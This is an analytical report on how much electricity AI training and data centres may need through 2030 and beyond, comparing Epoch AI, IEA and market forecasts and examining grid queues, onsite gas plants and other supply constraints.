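### What Epoch AI has revised since 2024

Epoch AI has become less worried about power. Its *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) tested the idea of spreading training across a network of sites with a detailed plan for a 10 GW run. The summary mentions a dozen sites, but the detailed plan uses 23, spread across the eastern United States from Illinois to Georgia. Each would be near a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. One such plant, Rock Springs in Maryland, generates only 2% of what it could in a year because it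 runs just when local demand peaks.

The data centres would exchange updates over 4,800 km of fibre. Epoch AI assumed that the model would process 1.1 billion tokens between updates, compared with 60 million in the 2024 study, so computing each update would take nearly 5 seconds. Each exchange would take under a quarter of a second, so even if computing stopped during exchanges, a 100-day run would take at most 5 extra days. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data-centre buildings.

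Epoch AI concluded that securing power remains a major challenge but is unlikely to slow AI's growth significantly. Its plan shows that distance is not a major obstacle, but it is weaker evidence that the electricity is available. Epoch AI doubts that the power plants in the plan would be ready to provide so much capacity, and uses them to show that companies could probably find it nearby.

The plan also falls short of the 2024 target. With 2025 chips, 10 GW would deliver 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, so a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take 400 days. The 2024 study needed only 6 GW because it assumed five or six years of chip improvements.

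By December 2025, four Epoch AI researchers had argued in a newsletter that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, according to Epoch AI's energy pages. The 2024 study's estimate of AI's share of US capacity, 30 GW in 2030, now looks too low, since Ostrovsky's July 2026 projection has the United States reaching about 100 GW. If one company could gather the same 26% share of that, it would have about 26 GW for a training run.

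The forecast for training compute has moved the other way. In a 2025 podcast, Sevilla and Edelman of Epoch AI discussed whether the recent growth of about 5-fold a year could last. One of them expected it to slow to between 2.5- and 3-fold a year within two or three years, mainly because training runs would stop getting longer. Developers could maintain the old pace for a couple of years by using whole clusters for single runs, but the speaker doubted they would.

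Both still expected a training run of about 10^29 FLOP by 2030, half of the 2024 figure. This is roughly consistent with growth of 2.5- to 3-fold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, which would give between 5 × 10^28 and 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP after five years. The slowdown would come from developers' choices about time, and more electricity would do little to prevent it.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, kept the faster trend, with training compute growing 4- to 5-fold a year, power for the leading systems 2.1-fold and AI's total energy demand 1.6-fold. It concludes that this growth could continue to 2030 if investment keeps growing, and lists energy among the possible obstacles, along with chips, regulation and investors' confidence.

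The largest training runs can grow faster than total installed computing capacity for a while because they start from a small share of it. In 2025, each used about 2.5% of that capacity while it ran. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and installed capacity 2.3-fold, that share would reach the 2024 study's 26% in about three and a half years, or early 2029. Longer runs would delay this a little. After that, the largest runs could grow only about as fast as installed capacity, and a shortage of electricity for AI as a whole would directly limit them.

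The report's figure for total energy already looks out of date. Its main findings project that AI data centres will use 1.2% of the world's electricity by 2030, although its introduction says they could easily exceed 2%. If world demand grows by 3.6% a year from 28,600 TWh in 2025, 1.2% would be about 410 TWh. At growth of 1.6-fold a year, that implies AI used only about 40 TWh in 2025. But the 30 GW of chips sold as of 2025 would use 158 TWh at an average load of 60%, about four times as much. The growth rate may still be right, but from that higher starting point it would take AI past 410 TWh around 2027 and to nearly 5% of world demand in 2030.

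### Models in which investment creates the supply

Economists usually treat a shortage as a matter of price. On this view, electricity supply depends on expected profit, because somebody will pay for the power stations if AI is valuable enough.

In Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous (GATE) model, published in 2025, investment pays for computing and research, which together raise effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks. This raises output, some of which is reinvested. The model includes adjustment costs, which make rapid expansion more expensive than gradual expansion.

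GATE doesn't model electricity separately in this loop, so it doesn't forecast how many gigawatts AI will need. A user who expected power to run short could raise the adjustment costs, which would make investment build up more slowly. But this treats a five-year wait for a grid connection as an added expense, when a company may be unable to shorten the wait at any price.

In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that the power supply for a training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030, so a developer that could afford the chips could probably afford the power too. It also noted that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so investing trillions of dollars would make economic sense if AI could take over even a small part of their work. But Epoch AI did not base its ceiling on these economic arguments, because money can't always speed up transmission lines and permits.

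The 2026 models by Gui and Dai and by Kim and colleagues represent energy more directly. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, prices adjust until supply meets demand, so a shortage would raise the price and reduce use somewhat. Neither model has a date when AI runs out of power or includes the years of waiting that most worried Epoch AI.

### Sceptics on energy and money

Some people expect AI's growth to slow much sooner than these forecasts suggest. Their reasons often mix limits on energy with limits on funding, but either could slow growth without the other.

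*Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is largely about how long infrastructure takes to build. It starts from a planned $100 billion data centre that would take until 2028 to build and hold about 3 million chips. If each new generation of infrastructure takes four years and holds ten times as many chips, the number of chips grows only 1.8-fold a year. A later generation might need 25 new power plant units and take even longer. The post estimates that overall growth would fall to about 4-fold a year, from 6-fold or more.

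This argument would apply even if money were unlimited, but two of its premises have weakened. One was that developers could not efficiently split training between distant sites, but Epoch AI's 10 GW plan suggests they can. The other was the time needed to build a site. The largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, half the time the post assumed.

Replies to *Actually, Power Plants May Be an AI Training Bottleneck*, a post on the forum LessWrong, show why it is hard to settle whether power supply will limit AI training. One commenter suggested building data centres in the desert, covering a few square kilometres nearby with solar panels, and buying cheap grid power at night. A square kilometre gives roughly 100 MW at midday if panels cover half the ground and convert a fifth of the sunlight. A few square kilometres could therefore power a large 2024 cluster at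 midday, but a 1 GW site would need at least ten and would still depend on the grid after dark. Another reply was that researchers could reduce the need for power by finding more efficient methods, but that depends on how well research goes without more compute.

Companies have reported power shortages. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said on a podcast that his company would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy, as Epoch AI noted in 2025. This is evidence that power limited some projects at the time, but it does not show that AI computing as a whole had slowed. The total computing power of chips sold has kept growing since then.

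The philosopher Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027, but his argument is mainly about the cost of computation. Developers have recently made large gains with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. This was cheap at first because it took only a small part of the computation for training. Once reinforcement learning makes up half of the total, increasing it another tenfold makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. Models that reason for longer also cost more every time someone uses them. Most of the cost is in the chips, so free electricity would barely reduce it.

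According to Epoch AI, capital spending by the largest cloud companies was on course to exceed their incoming cash by the end of 2026, so further growth would depend more on borrowing and outside investors. But in its study of Anthropic, Epoch AI found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. It estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

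If money ran out first, companies would order fewer chips, and power would become easier to get. If power ran out first, companies would own chips they couldn't plug in and would cut their orders only later. Neither shortage had clearly happened by November 2026. Broadcom, which makes AI chips for Google, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of the year as in the second. Demand was also strong. In May, Epoch AI found that use of AI models was growing much faster than the capacity to run them. Ord's forecast is about 2027 and later, so this evidence doesn't yet count against it.

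### How the forecasts compare

The forecasts' gigawatt figures are not directly comparable because some cover one training run or cluster, while others cover all AI in a country or the world.

| Forecast | Yearly growth in compute | Implied power | How supply enters | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | About 3× for the largest cluster | 100 GW for one cluster in 2030 | US gas could provide it | Investors pay for a trillion-dollar cluster |
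| Epoch AI, 2024 | 4× for the largest run | 6 GW needed and about 8 GW available in 2030 | A limit, taken from industry forecasts | Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars |
| METR, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Left out | The past trend continues |
| Dean, 2025 | 2.25× for the world's stock | 62 GW worldwide at the end of 2027 | Calculated but not tested | Chip makers expand as expected |
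| Epoch AI and EPRI, 2025 | 4.2× for the largest run | 4–16 GW for one run in 2030 | Not modelled in detail | Past trends mostly continue |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Not stated | At least 50 GW in the US by 2028 | A problem for government to solve | Larger models keep getting better |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | 4–5× for the largest run | 1.2% of world electricity in 2030 | Judged feasible | Investment keeps growing |
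| GATE, 2025 | A result of the model | Not stated | Investors buy it | AI can automate valuable work |

Every forecast in the table that gives a power figure requires more electricity for AI, but none requires growth in total primary energy. The forecasters compare AI's needs with US generating capacity, the output of power stations or world electricity demand. Only Kim and colleagues' simulation covers the whole energy system, and it treats total energy use as a result rather than a condition for AI growth.

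Leaving primary energy out of the forecasts makes little difference at this scale. At full load all year, Dean's 62 GW would use 543 TWh, or 0.33% of the world's total energy supply in 2025. If gas plants of average efficiency generated all of it, they would burn fuel equal to about 0.7% of that supply. Aschenbrenner's 100 GW cluster would use 0.5%, or 1.2% if it ran on gas. For comparison, the world's energy supply grew by 1.7% in 2025.

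The choice of power source still affects total primary energy demand. Aschenbrenner's cluster and Epoch AI's 23-site plan would both require more natural gas. The 23-site plan would add about 0.7 EJ a year if all 10 GW ran constantly, unless gas use fell elsewhere. With wind or solar, the same 10 GW would add less than half as much.

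## What do energy agencies project for data centres, and how reliable are such projections?

Energy agencies and market researchers mostly expect data centres to use about 1,000 TWh of electricity in 2030, roughly twice as much as in 2025 and about 3% of the world total. Their projections are similar partly because they rely on similar chip sales data. Earlier projections were wrong by up to half over five years and by far more over longer periods, most often because forecasters underestimated efficiency gains.

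### How the IEA builds its outlook

The IEA starts from industry figures for how many servers manufacturers have shipped and how many they expect to ship over the next five years. Servers with AI chips matter most because they use the most power. The IEA estimates how many servers are running, how much power each uses and how heavily their owners use them, then adds electricity for storage, networking and cooling.

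Projections of data centre electricity use are sensitive to small changes in annual server shipments because those changes accumulate. The IEA projected in April 2026 that manufacturers would ship about 20 GW of AI servers a year by 2030. If those servers ran at 60% of full power on average, and cooling and electrical losses added another 40%, one year's shipments would use about 147 TWh annually. On the same assumptions, if shipments exceeded expectations by 2 GW a year for five years, annual consumption would end up about 74 TWh higher.

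Satellite images provide a partial check on projections. They can confirm that a data centre and its cooling equipment exist, but not how heavily its servers are used. The IEA tracks 93 large AI sites, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Their estimated capacity grew tenfold in 24 months to 17 GW in September 2026, and should reach about 50 GW when all are complete.

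The IEA also lowers its projection to account for shortages of memory chips, chip packaging, power equipment and grid connections, which it expects to last several years.

### How the projection for 2030 has changed

The IEA's central projection for data centre electricity use in 2030 has risen by only 6% in 19 months. It was 945 TWh in April 2025 and 950 TWh in the IEA's update a year later. Asianet Newsable reports that it is 1,000 TWh in *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026), the central projection of the *World Energy Outlook* that the IEA published on 19 November 2026.

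AI investment grew enormously over the same period, but Kauf (2026) explained in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, that shortages had kept the outlook close to its earlier path. In the projection she presented, electricity use triples at AI-focused data centres between 2025 and 2030 and rises by 40% at conventional ones. The IEA projected that AI-focused data centres would use about 465 TWh in 2030, which implies about 150 TWh in 2025.

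AI plays a larger role in the November projection, with AI-focused facilities accounting for about 75% of the increase to 1,000 TWh, or some 385 TWh. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* puts their increase at 350 TWh over four years. AI-focused data centres would therefore use roughly 500 to 540 TWh in 2030, so AI probably explains most or all of the upward revision.

Some news reports in 2025 had already given a figure above 1,000 TWh. PC Gamer's *Report estimates AI energy demands will quadruple in the next few years*, for example, reports that the energy needed to supply data centres is projected to grow from 460 TWh in 2024 to more than 1,000 TWh in 2030. These figures measure the electricity that power stations must generate, including what is lost on the way, while the 945 TWh is what data centres consume. The rise to 1,000 TWh in November 2026 is therefore real, though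 small.

Even at 1,000 TWh, data centres would account for just under 10% of the growth in global electricity demand between 2025 and 2030. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports an IEA forecast that world consumption will rise from 28,200 TWh to 33,600 TWh over that period. Data centres would contribute about 515 TWh of that 5,400 TWh rise.

### The IEA's cases for 2035

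In April 2025 the IEA published three alternatives to its central projection, which it calls the Base Case.

| Case | Main assumption | Use in 2035 | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster AI adoption and fewer supply problems | Over 1,700 TWh | 4.4% |
| Base | Current trends, with some shortages | About 1,200 TWh | About 3% |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for AI, better hardware and software | About 970 TWh | 2.6% |
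| Headwinds | Slower AI adoption and more local delays | About 700 TWh | Under 2% |

The highest case is almost two and a half times the lowest. In its 2026 update, the IEA judged that shortages had made Lift-Off less likely in the next few years, but that demand after 2030 could be higher than it had expected.

The Base Case figure for 2035 is the weakest part of the outlook. In the Base Case, consumption grows by about 14% a year from 2025 to 2030, then by only about 5% a year to 2035. Yet the IEA expects shortages to ease after 2030, which should make faster growth easier. The industry's shipment projections cover only five years, so the later figures depend much more on judgement about how useful and efficient AI will become.

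### What other forecasters count

Gartner, a US market research company, forecast in November 2025 that the world's data centres would use 980 TWh in 2030, up from 448 TWh in 2025. It expected AI-optimised servers to use 432 TWh of the 2030 total, up from 93 TWh in 2025. The 2025 figure fits the IEA's 150 TWh if Gartner counted only the servers, since servers use about 60% of a data centre's electricity. For 2030, the same adjustment would give AI about 720 TWh, well above the IEA's figure, even though the two forecasts have similar totals for all data centres.

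The investment bank Goldman Sachs forecast in February 2025 that data centres' power demand would be as much as 165% higher in 2030 than in 2023. Applied to the IEA's consumption estimates, that increase gives about 980 TWh. Goldman Sachs also expected 122 GW of data-centre capacity in 2030, about half of what the IEA expects, but its capacity figures seem closer to average use than to the most that sites could draw. It put the market's power use in early 2025 at about 55 GW, which matches the IEA's figure for data centres' average draw that year.

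*New Energy Outlook 2025*, from Bloomberg's energy research arm, BloombergNEF, projects that the world's data centres will use 1,200 TWh in 2035, the same as the IEA's Base Case, and 3,700 TWh in 2050. For the United States, BloombergNEF forecast in April 2025 that data-centre capacity would grow from 35 GW in 2024 to 78 GW in 2035. In December it raised the 2035 figure by 36%, to 106 GW.

DNV, a Norwegian company that advises on and certifies energy projects, forecasts in its *Energy Transition Outlook 2025* that AI will use about 3% of the world's electricity in 2040. This is more cautious than the IEA's forecast, in which AI-focused data centres already use about 1.5% in 2030.

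Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, reported in December 2024 that US data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. It projected that they would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028. The IEA's 2025 projection implies about 425 TWh for the United States in 2030, much less than the laboratory's upper figure for two years earlier.

| Forecast | What it counts | Projection |
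|---|---|---|
| IEA, November 2026 | Consumption, all data centres, world | 1,000 TWh in 2030 |
| Gartner, 2025 | Consumption, all data centres, world | 980 TWh in 2030 |
| Gartner, 2025 | Consumption, AI servers, world | 432 TWh in 2030 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2025 | Power demand, all data centres, world | Up to 165% above 2023 in 2030 |
| BloombergNEF, 2025 | Consumption, all data centres, world | 1,200 TWh in 2035 |
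| BloombergNEF, 2025 | Capacity, all data centres, US | 106 GW in 2035 |
| DNV, 2025 | Consumption, AI only, world | 3% of electricity in 2040 |
| Berkeley Lab, 2024 | Consumption, all data centres, US | 325–580 TWh in 2028 |

The agreement among forecasts around 1,000 TWh is weaker evidence than it looks. Forecasters draw on the same few chip makers' sales and the same few technology companies' spending plans, so an error in those figures would affect all the forecasts.

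### Reconciling the agencies with AI forecasters

EPRI and Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that AI would have more than 100 GW of power capacity worldwide in 2030. The IEA's 1,000 TWh is an average of 114 GW for all the world's data centres combined. Most of the conflict between these figures, which would seem to leave less than 14 GW for video streaming, company records and everything else, comes from comparing capacity with average use.

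All the world's data centres together have about 120 GW of capacity today and should add another 120 GW by 2030, according to TechRadar's *IEA warns AI's $32 trillion infrastructure boom could strain power grids*. Average use of 114 GW would be 48% of the resulting 240 GW. The share is similar for 2026. If consumption rises by 17% again this year, it will average about 65 GW, or 54% of today's capacity.

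Average use is this low because operators fill new buildings with servers gradually, often ask for a larger grid connection than they first need, and keep spare capacity for busy periods and equipment failures. Berkeley Lab similarly assumed that data centres use half of their capacity on average when it converted its 325 to 580 TWh into 74 to 132 GW of capacity.

About three-quarters of the new capacity in the IEA's outlook, or 90 GW, would serve AI. Today's AI capacity is probably between 30 and about 50 GW. The lower figure is Epoch AI's estimate for all the chips sold as of 2025, and the higher one allows for growth in 2026. The outlook therefore implies about 120 to 140 GW of AI capacity in 2030, slightly more than EPRI and Epoch AI forecast.

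| Forecast for 2030 | Capacity | Average use | Electricity in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, all data centres | 240 GW | 114 GW | 1,000 TWh |
| IEA, AI-focused | 120–140 GW | 57–62 GW | 500–540 TWh |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, at 48% average load | 100 GW | 48 GW | 420 TWh |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, at full load | 100 GW | 100 GW | 876 TWh |

Raising the assumed average load on 240 GW by ten percentage points would add 210 TWh a year. AI clusters may run at higher average load than ordinary data centres because they cost too much to leave idle. In BloombergNEF's April 2025 forecast, average use of US data-centre capacity rises from 46% in 2024 to 63% in 2035.

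The agency projections still differ substantively from the newer AI forecasts. In July 2026, Ostrovsky projected that the United States alone would have about 100 GW of AI capacity by the end of the decade. If the country had half of the world's AI capacity, as EPRI expected, the world total would be about 200 GW; if it had three-quarters, the total would be about 133 GW. At 48% average load, AI would use between 560 and 840 TWh a year. Conventional data centres would add about 460 TWh, bringing the total to roughly 1,020 to 1,300 TWh.

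This gap comes mainly from different growth rates. Reaching the 120 to 140 GW implied by the IEA from 30 GW at the end of 2025 requires growth of 32% to 36% a year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected that AI's energy demand would grow 60% a year, which would bring capacity to about 315 GW after five years.

The IEA expects growth in AI chip sales to slow. Its April projections have yearly shipments growing by a factor of 2.2 between 2025 and 2030, or about 17% a year. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the chips sold has been growing 2.5-fold a year. With the usual assumption that efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year, that means their electricity demand has been growing about 1.8-fold a year. Newer chips each use more power, so electricity demand would grow faster than the 17% rise in shipments, but that explains only part of the difference.

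The limited supply of high-bandwidth memory is a reason to expect slower growth, as the IEA does. Analysts estimate that this supply can support at most 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027, or about 35 GW of data-centre capacity including cooling. Adding 35 GW a year for five years would raise the total from 30 GW to about 205 GW. Reaching 315 GW is therefore unlikely unless manufacturers expand memory production quickly after 2027, but memory supply would allow considerably more capacity than the IEA projects.

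### Speculative projects and double counting

Developers have proposed far more data centres than they are expected to build. In Britain, 140 proposed schemes could together need 50 GW, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. That is 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, and over 40% of the capacity the IEA expects the world to add by 2030.

Texas has an even longer list of connection requests. The IEA found that large users, mostly data centres, had asked the state's grid operator for 63 GW by December 2024 and over 230 GW by January 2026. The grid's record demand is 85 GW.

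Many of these requests are duplicates. Suppose an AI company needs one 1 GW site. It can't know which electricity company will connect it first, so it applies to three for 1 GW each. Two property developers who hope to have the company as a tenant each apply for 1 GW elsewhere. The grid operators then have 5 GW of requests for 1 GW of real demand. The site might use half its capacity on average, so 5 GW of requests would lead to average electricity use of 0.5 GW.

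Adding up company announcements creates similar errors. The firm that builds a site and the firm that rents it may both include it in their plans, and both may announce the project's final size when they have funding only for its first stage. Applying for a grid connection has often been cheap, while missing a place in the queue could delay a project by years, so developers have had good reason to apply early and repeatedly.

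Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026) reports that some governments' new grid-connection rules favour better-founded applications, sites that bring their own power and data centres that can reduce their use when the grid is short of power. These rules should make queues a better guide to demand, but they could also shorten a queue sharply without reducing the number of data centres that companies build.

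The IEA's method is more reliable than adding up grid requests because it uses server shipments, which avoid much of this problem: a manufacturer can deliver each server only once. It can still be wrong if customers order more chips than they need during a shortage and cancel later, or if finished servers wait in storage for a building with power.

### The record of past forecasts

Peter Huber and Mark Mills made the best-known early forecast in a 1999 *Forbes* article, *Dig more coal — the PCs are coming*. They estimated that the internet used 8% of US electricity, and that the digital economy would use half of the grid's power within about ten years. Researchers at Berkeley Lab, led by Jonathan Koomey, found that the 8% figure was about eight times too high, partly because Huber and Mills assumed a typical computer and its accessories drew around 1,000 watts, several times what researchers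 had measured. In 2023, US data centres still used only 4.4% of the country's electricity.

Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler made a more careful attempt in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* (2015). They projected how much data people would send and process, then assumed that the electricity needed for each unit would fall at a steady rate. Their middle projection for data centres in 2030 was 2,967 TWh, with a range of 1,137 to 7,933 TWh. The IEA's current projection of 1,000 TWh is below their lowest figure, even though Andrae and Edler made their forecast before the boom in generative AI.

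Eric Masanet, Arman Shehabi and colleagues (2020) explained what had gone wrong in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*. They counted servers, storage and network equipment and estimated the power each used, instead of starting from internet traffic. They found that data centres used about 205 TWh in 2018, only 6% more than in 2010, although the amount of computing had grown by 550%.

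Forecasts that count equipment have come closer, but they have been wrong in both directions.

| Forecast | Projection | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US Environmental Protection Agency, 2007 | Over 100 TWh in the US in 2011 | About 70 TWh |
| Berkeley Lab, 2016 | 73 TWh in the US in 2020 | 76 TWh by 2018 |
| Alex de Vries, 2023 | AI servers worldwide use 85–134 TWh more by 2027 | 93 TWh in total in 2025 |
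| IEA, January 2024 | About 640 TWh worldwide in 2026 | About 570 TWh if growth stays at 17% |

The 2007 forecast was too high because companies soon learned to run data centres much more efficiently, and a recession followed. Berkeley Lab's 2016 forecast was too low because the lab expected electricity use to stay flat. De Vries estimated AI's future electricity use from Nvidia's expected server sales, which grew faster than he had assumed. Gartner estimates that AI servers reached the lower end of his range two years early.

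The IEA's 2024 forecast was about 800 TWh for data centres and cryptocurrencies together, including 160 TWh for cryptocurrencies that the table leaves out. The forecast now looks around 13% too high, but some reports presented the top of its range, 1,050 TWh, as what would happen. The 17% growth in 2025 was in line with the IEA's projection from that year, but one year is a short test for a forecast that extends to 2035.

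### Whether efficiency could lower demand again

Between 2010 and 2018, the amount of computing in data centres grew by about 26% a year, but the electricity needed for each unit of computing fell by about 20% a year, so total electricity use barely changed. Part of that fall came from better servers, and part came from changes that companies could make only once. They replaced many nearly idle machines with a few busy ones, using software that lets several programs share a server. They also moved work from small server rooms to large data centres that use much less electricity for cooling.

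AI data centres have fewer of these easy savings left, since the most efficient centres already use little power for cooling. Masanet and colleagues expected the known savings to offset only about one more doubling of computing.

Computing is also growing much faster now. It tripled in 2025, while the efficiency of leading chips improves by about 40% a year. AI's electricity use would stop rising only if growth in computing slowed to that rate or chip efficiency improved several times faster than it does now.

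A smaller surprise is quite possible. In the IEA's outlook, electricity use at AI-focused data centres grows by about 28% a year. If the energy efficiency of chips improves by 40% a year, AI computing can grow 1.8-fold a year. If efficiency improved by 60% a year instead, the top of the uncertainty range for leading chips, the same growth in computing would need only about 260 TWh for AI in 2030, and all data centres together would use close to 750 TWh.

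But the rebound effect would probably cancel part of that saving. Consumption is therefore more likely to flatten, as it did in the 2010s, because of weak demand or a loss of funding than because of better technology. In the IEA's Headwinds case, AI adoption is slow enough for efficiency gains to offset growth in demand, and consumption levels off at around 700 TWh.

A range of about 700 to 1,300 TWh is a better guide to data-centre electricity consumption in 2030 than the single figure of 1,000 TWh. Data on the growth in chip shipments over the next two years should narrow that range. If shipments keep growing much faster than the IEA expects and companies can connect the chips to power, consumption will probably be in the upper half.

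## What limits how fast electricity can reach data centres?

For the rest of this decade, the main difficulty in powering AI is getting electricity to particular sites on time. The world has enough energy, since data centres use less than 2% of its electricity. But their demand is concentrated in a few places, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). New lines, transformers and power stations in those places take longer to build than the data centres. The IEA estimated in 2025 that grid constraints could delay around 20% of the data-centre capacity that companies plan to build worldwide by 2030.

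### From request to power

A company that wants grid power for a large data centre first applies for a connection. Engineers at the grid operator, the body that balances supply and demand across a region, then simulate the network at its busiest hour with the new site attached. If a line or substation would overload, they work out which upgrades would prevent it and what these would cost.

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) describes the remaining steps. The applicant looks at the bill and decides whether to continue. If so, the operator designs the physical connection and quotes a price for that too. The electricity company starts work on the upgrades only after the two sides sign an agreement.

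US grid operators have traditionally taken connection requests in order of arrival and charged little for a place in the queue, which encourages speculative and duplicate applications. Applicants have withdrawn 72% of the requests they submitted since 2000. A withdrawal can delay the projects behind it, because engineers may have to redo studies that assumed the departing project would pay for certain upgrades. After one such restudy, an operating wind farm's bill for grid upgrades rose from $33.5 million to $99 million. Operators now often study projects in groups so that one withdrawal matters less.

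New power stations go through a similar queue, so a data centre may have to wait both for its own connection and for the plant that will supply it. Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow* puts all US connection requests at 1,840 GW, which is more than the country's total generating capacity. Electrek reports that the IEA counts over 2,500 GW of power plants, batteries and large electricity users in queues worldwide.

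Some regions also lack generating capacity for the hours of highest demand. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains why in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. US generating capacity has grown by 172 GW since 2010, to 1,318 GW. But the capacity operators can rely on at peak times has barely changed, because much of the growth was in wind and solar while coal plants closed. When a plant closes, operators have to replace it before they can promise power to new customers.

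The upgrades need scarce equipment. A large site can't use power straight from a high-voltage line, so it needs transformers to lower the voltage. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summarising the agency's findings, reports that manufacturers are expanding existing factories modestly and planning few new ones. Long-distance lines take even longer to build. Allianz calculates that the United States would need to build about 8,000 km of high-voltage lines a year to meet projected demand, around ten times its current pace.

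Developers also need permits, such as those for air pollution from generators and rainwater runoff from building sites. Texas stopped issuing these permits to data centres for eight weeks in the autumn of 2026, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

Waits vary widely, and even the typical wait for a new power station is longer than companies want. Companies typically ask for a gigawatt within two years, according to Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh (Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*).

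| Stage | Wait | Where | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the data centre | Under 2 years | United States | Allianz |
| From connection request to signed agreement | 34 months (median) | United States, agreements signed in 2023 | Works in Progress |
| From connection request to a working power station | 5 years (median) | United States, plants that opened in 2025 | Osmonbekov |
| Grid power for a data centre | Up to 7 years | Northern Virginia | CSIS |
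| Delivery of a transformer | 2–3 years | IEA estimate | *The IEA Weighs in* |
| Delivery of a gas turbine | 5 years | IEA estimate | *The IEA Weighs in* |

These waits overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the delay. A company can order transformers while engineers study its request, and the opening date depends on the slowest item. A long wait in one region also doesn't hold up every project, because companies that train models don't need to be near their users and can look for places with shorter waits. Northern Virginia is the world's largest data-centre market and one of the most congested, but CSIS notes that Louisiana and Mississippi, which had almost no data centres, have attracted projects of several gigawatts.

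### Gas plants at the data centre

A developer can avoid the queue by generating its own electricity. When xAI opened its Memphis site in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so it installed 422 MW of gas turbines. Ostrovsky credits this approach with getting a 140 MW data centre running in 122 days. But xAI rented mobile generators, which cost far more to run than a large power station. Levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, also rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods.

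Onsite plants also need spare capacity. On a grid, hundreds of power stations back each other up when one fails. A data centre without that support needs its own backup and enough capacity to handle sudden changes in its demand. The IEA calculates that developers need to build 30% to 70% more onsite gas capacity than the data centre requires, so a 1 GW site would need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of plant.

Building onsite gas plants for data centres adds to the shortage of turbines. Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, and CSIS judged that a project ordering its equipment that year was unlikely to open before 2030, even though building a gas plant can take as little as a year. The IEA therefore doubts that onsite gas is a faster way to get power for the industry as a whole, even if it was faster for the first companies to try it.

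Developers have not started building most of the proposed plants. Kauf shows 47 GW of onsite gas projects for US data centres, and the IEA's satellite images indicate that developers have begun clearing land or building at about a fifth of projects. *The IEA Weighs in* puts onsite power of all kinds at 70 GW, of which only 5.6 GW is under construction.

The IEA expects that 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. If that range is the plants' total capacity, some of it must be kept spare, and the rest could supply about 9 to 21 GW of data centres. That is 7% to 17% of the 120 GW of data-centre capacity that the IEA expects the world to add by then.

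Turbine makers kept up with the US gas boom of the early 2000s, so the current shortage could ease if they became confident enough in future demand to expand. But new factories would take years to affect deliveries.

### Solar, batteries and nuclear power

Solar plants are quick to build, and US developers added a record 30 GW in 2024, but data centres also need power at night. PJM, which operates the largest US grid, between Chicago and the Atlantic coast, rates each kind of plant by the share of its capacity likely to be available when supplies are tightest. These ratings, reported by CSIS, show how much of each kind a developer would have to build to add 1 GW of dependable supply.

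| Type of plant | Share counted as dependable | Capacity needed for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 95% | 1.1 GW |
| Coal | 84% | 1.2 GW |
| Gas | 78% | 1.3 GW |
| Onshore wind | 34% | 2.9 GW |
| Solar | 13% | 7.7 GW |

Batteries can move solar electricity from midday to the evening, but most run down after a few hours, so they can't cover several dark days. US electricity companies are therefore planning a mix of sources. Dominion Energy, which serves Northern Virginia, has planned 12 GW of solar, 6 GW of gas, 6 GW of offshore wind and 4.5 GW of storage by 2039.

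Data centres also need batteries to smooth swings in their power demand before these reach the grid or an onsite generator. Thousands of AI chips start and stop work together, so the power their servers draw can swing by more than half of its maximum within a second. The IEA estimates that data centres could have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030.

Nuclear power can add only a little before then. CSIS lists three closed US reactors that owners were restarting or considering restarting: Three Mile Island Unit 1, Palisades and Duane Arnold. Their combined capacity is about 2.2 GW, and the other closed plants are too far dismantled to restart. Improvements to working reactors could add roughly 3 GW. CSIS doesn't expect new, smaller designs to contribute significantly until the mid-2030s.

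Keeping old plants open could have a larger effect. In 2023, analysts expected 70 to 100 GW of US coal plants to close by 2035. Each postponed closure lets a new plant serve new customers instead of replacing the old one. But 70% of the coal fleet is at least 40 years old, so this mostly delays the problem until the 2030s.

### Data centres that cut their use at peak times

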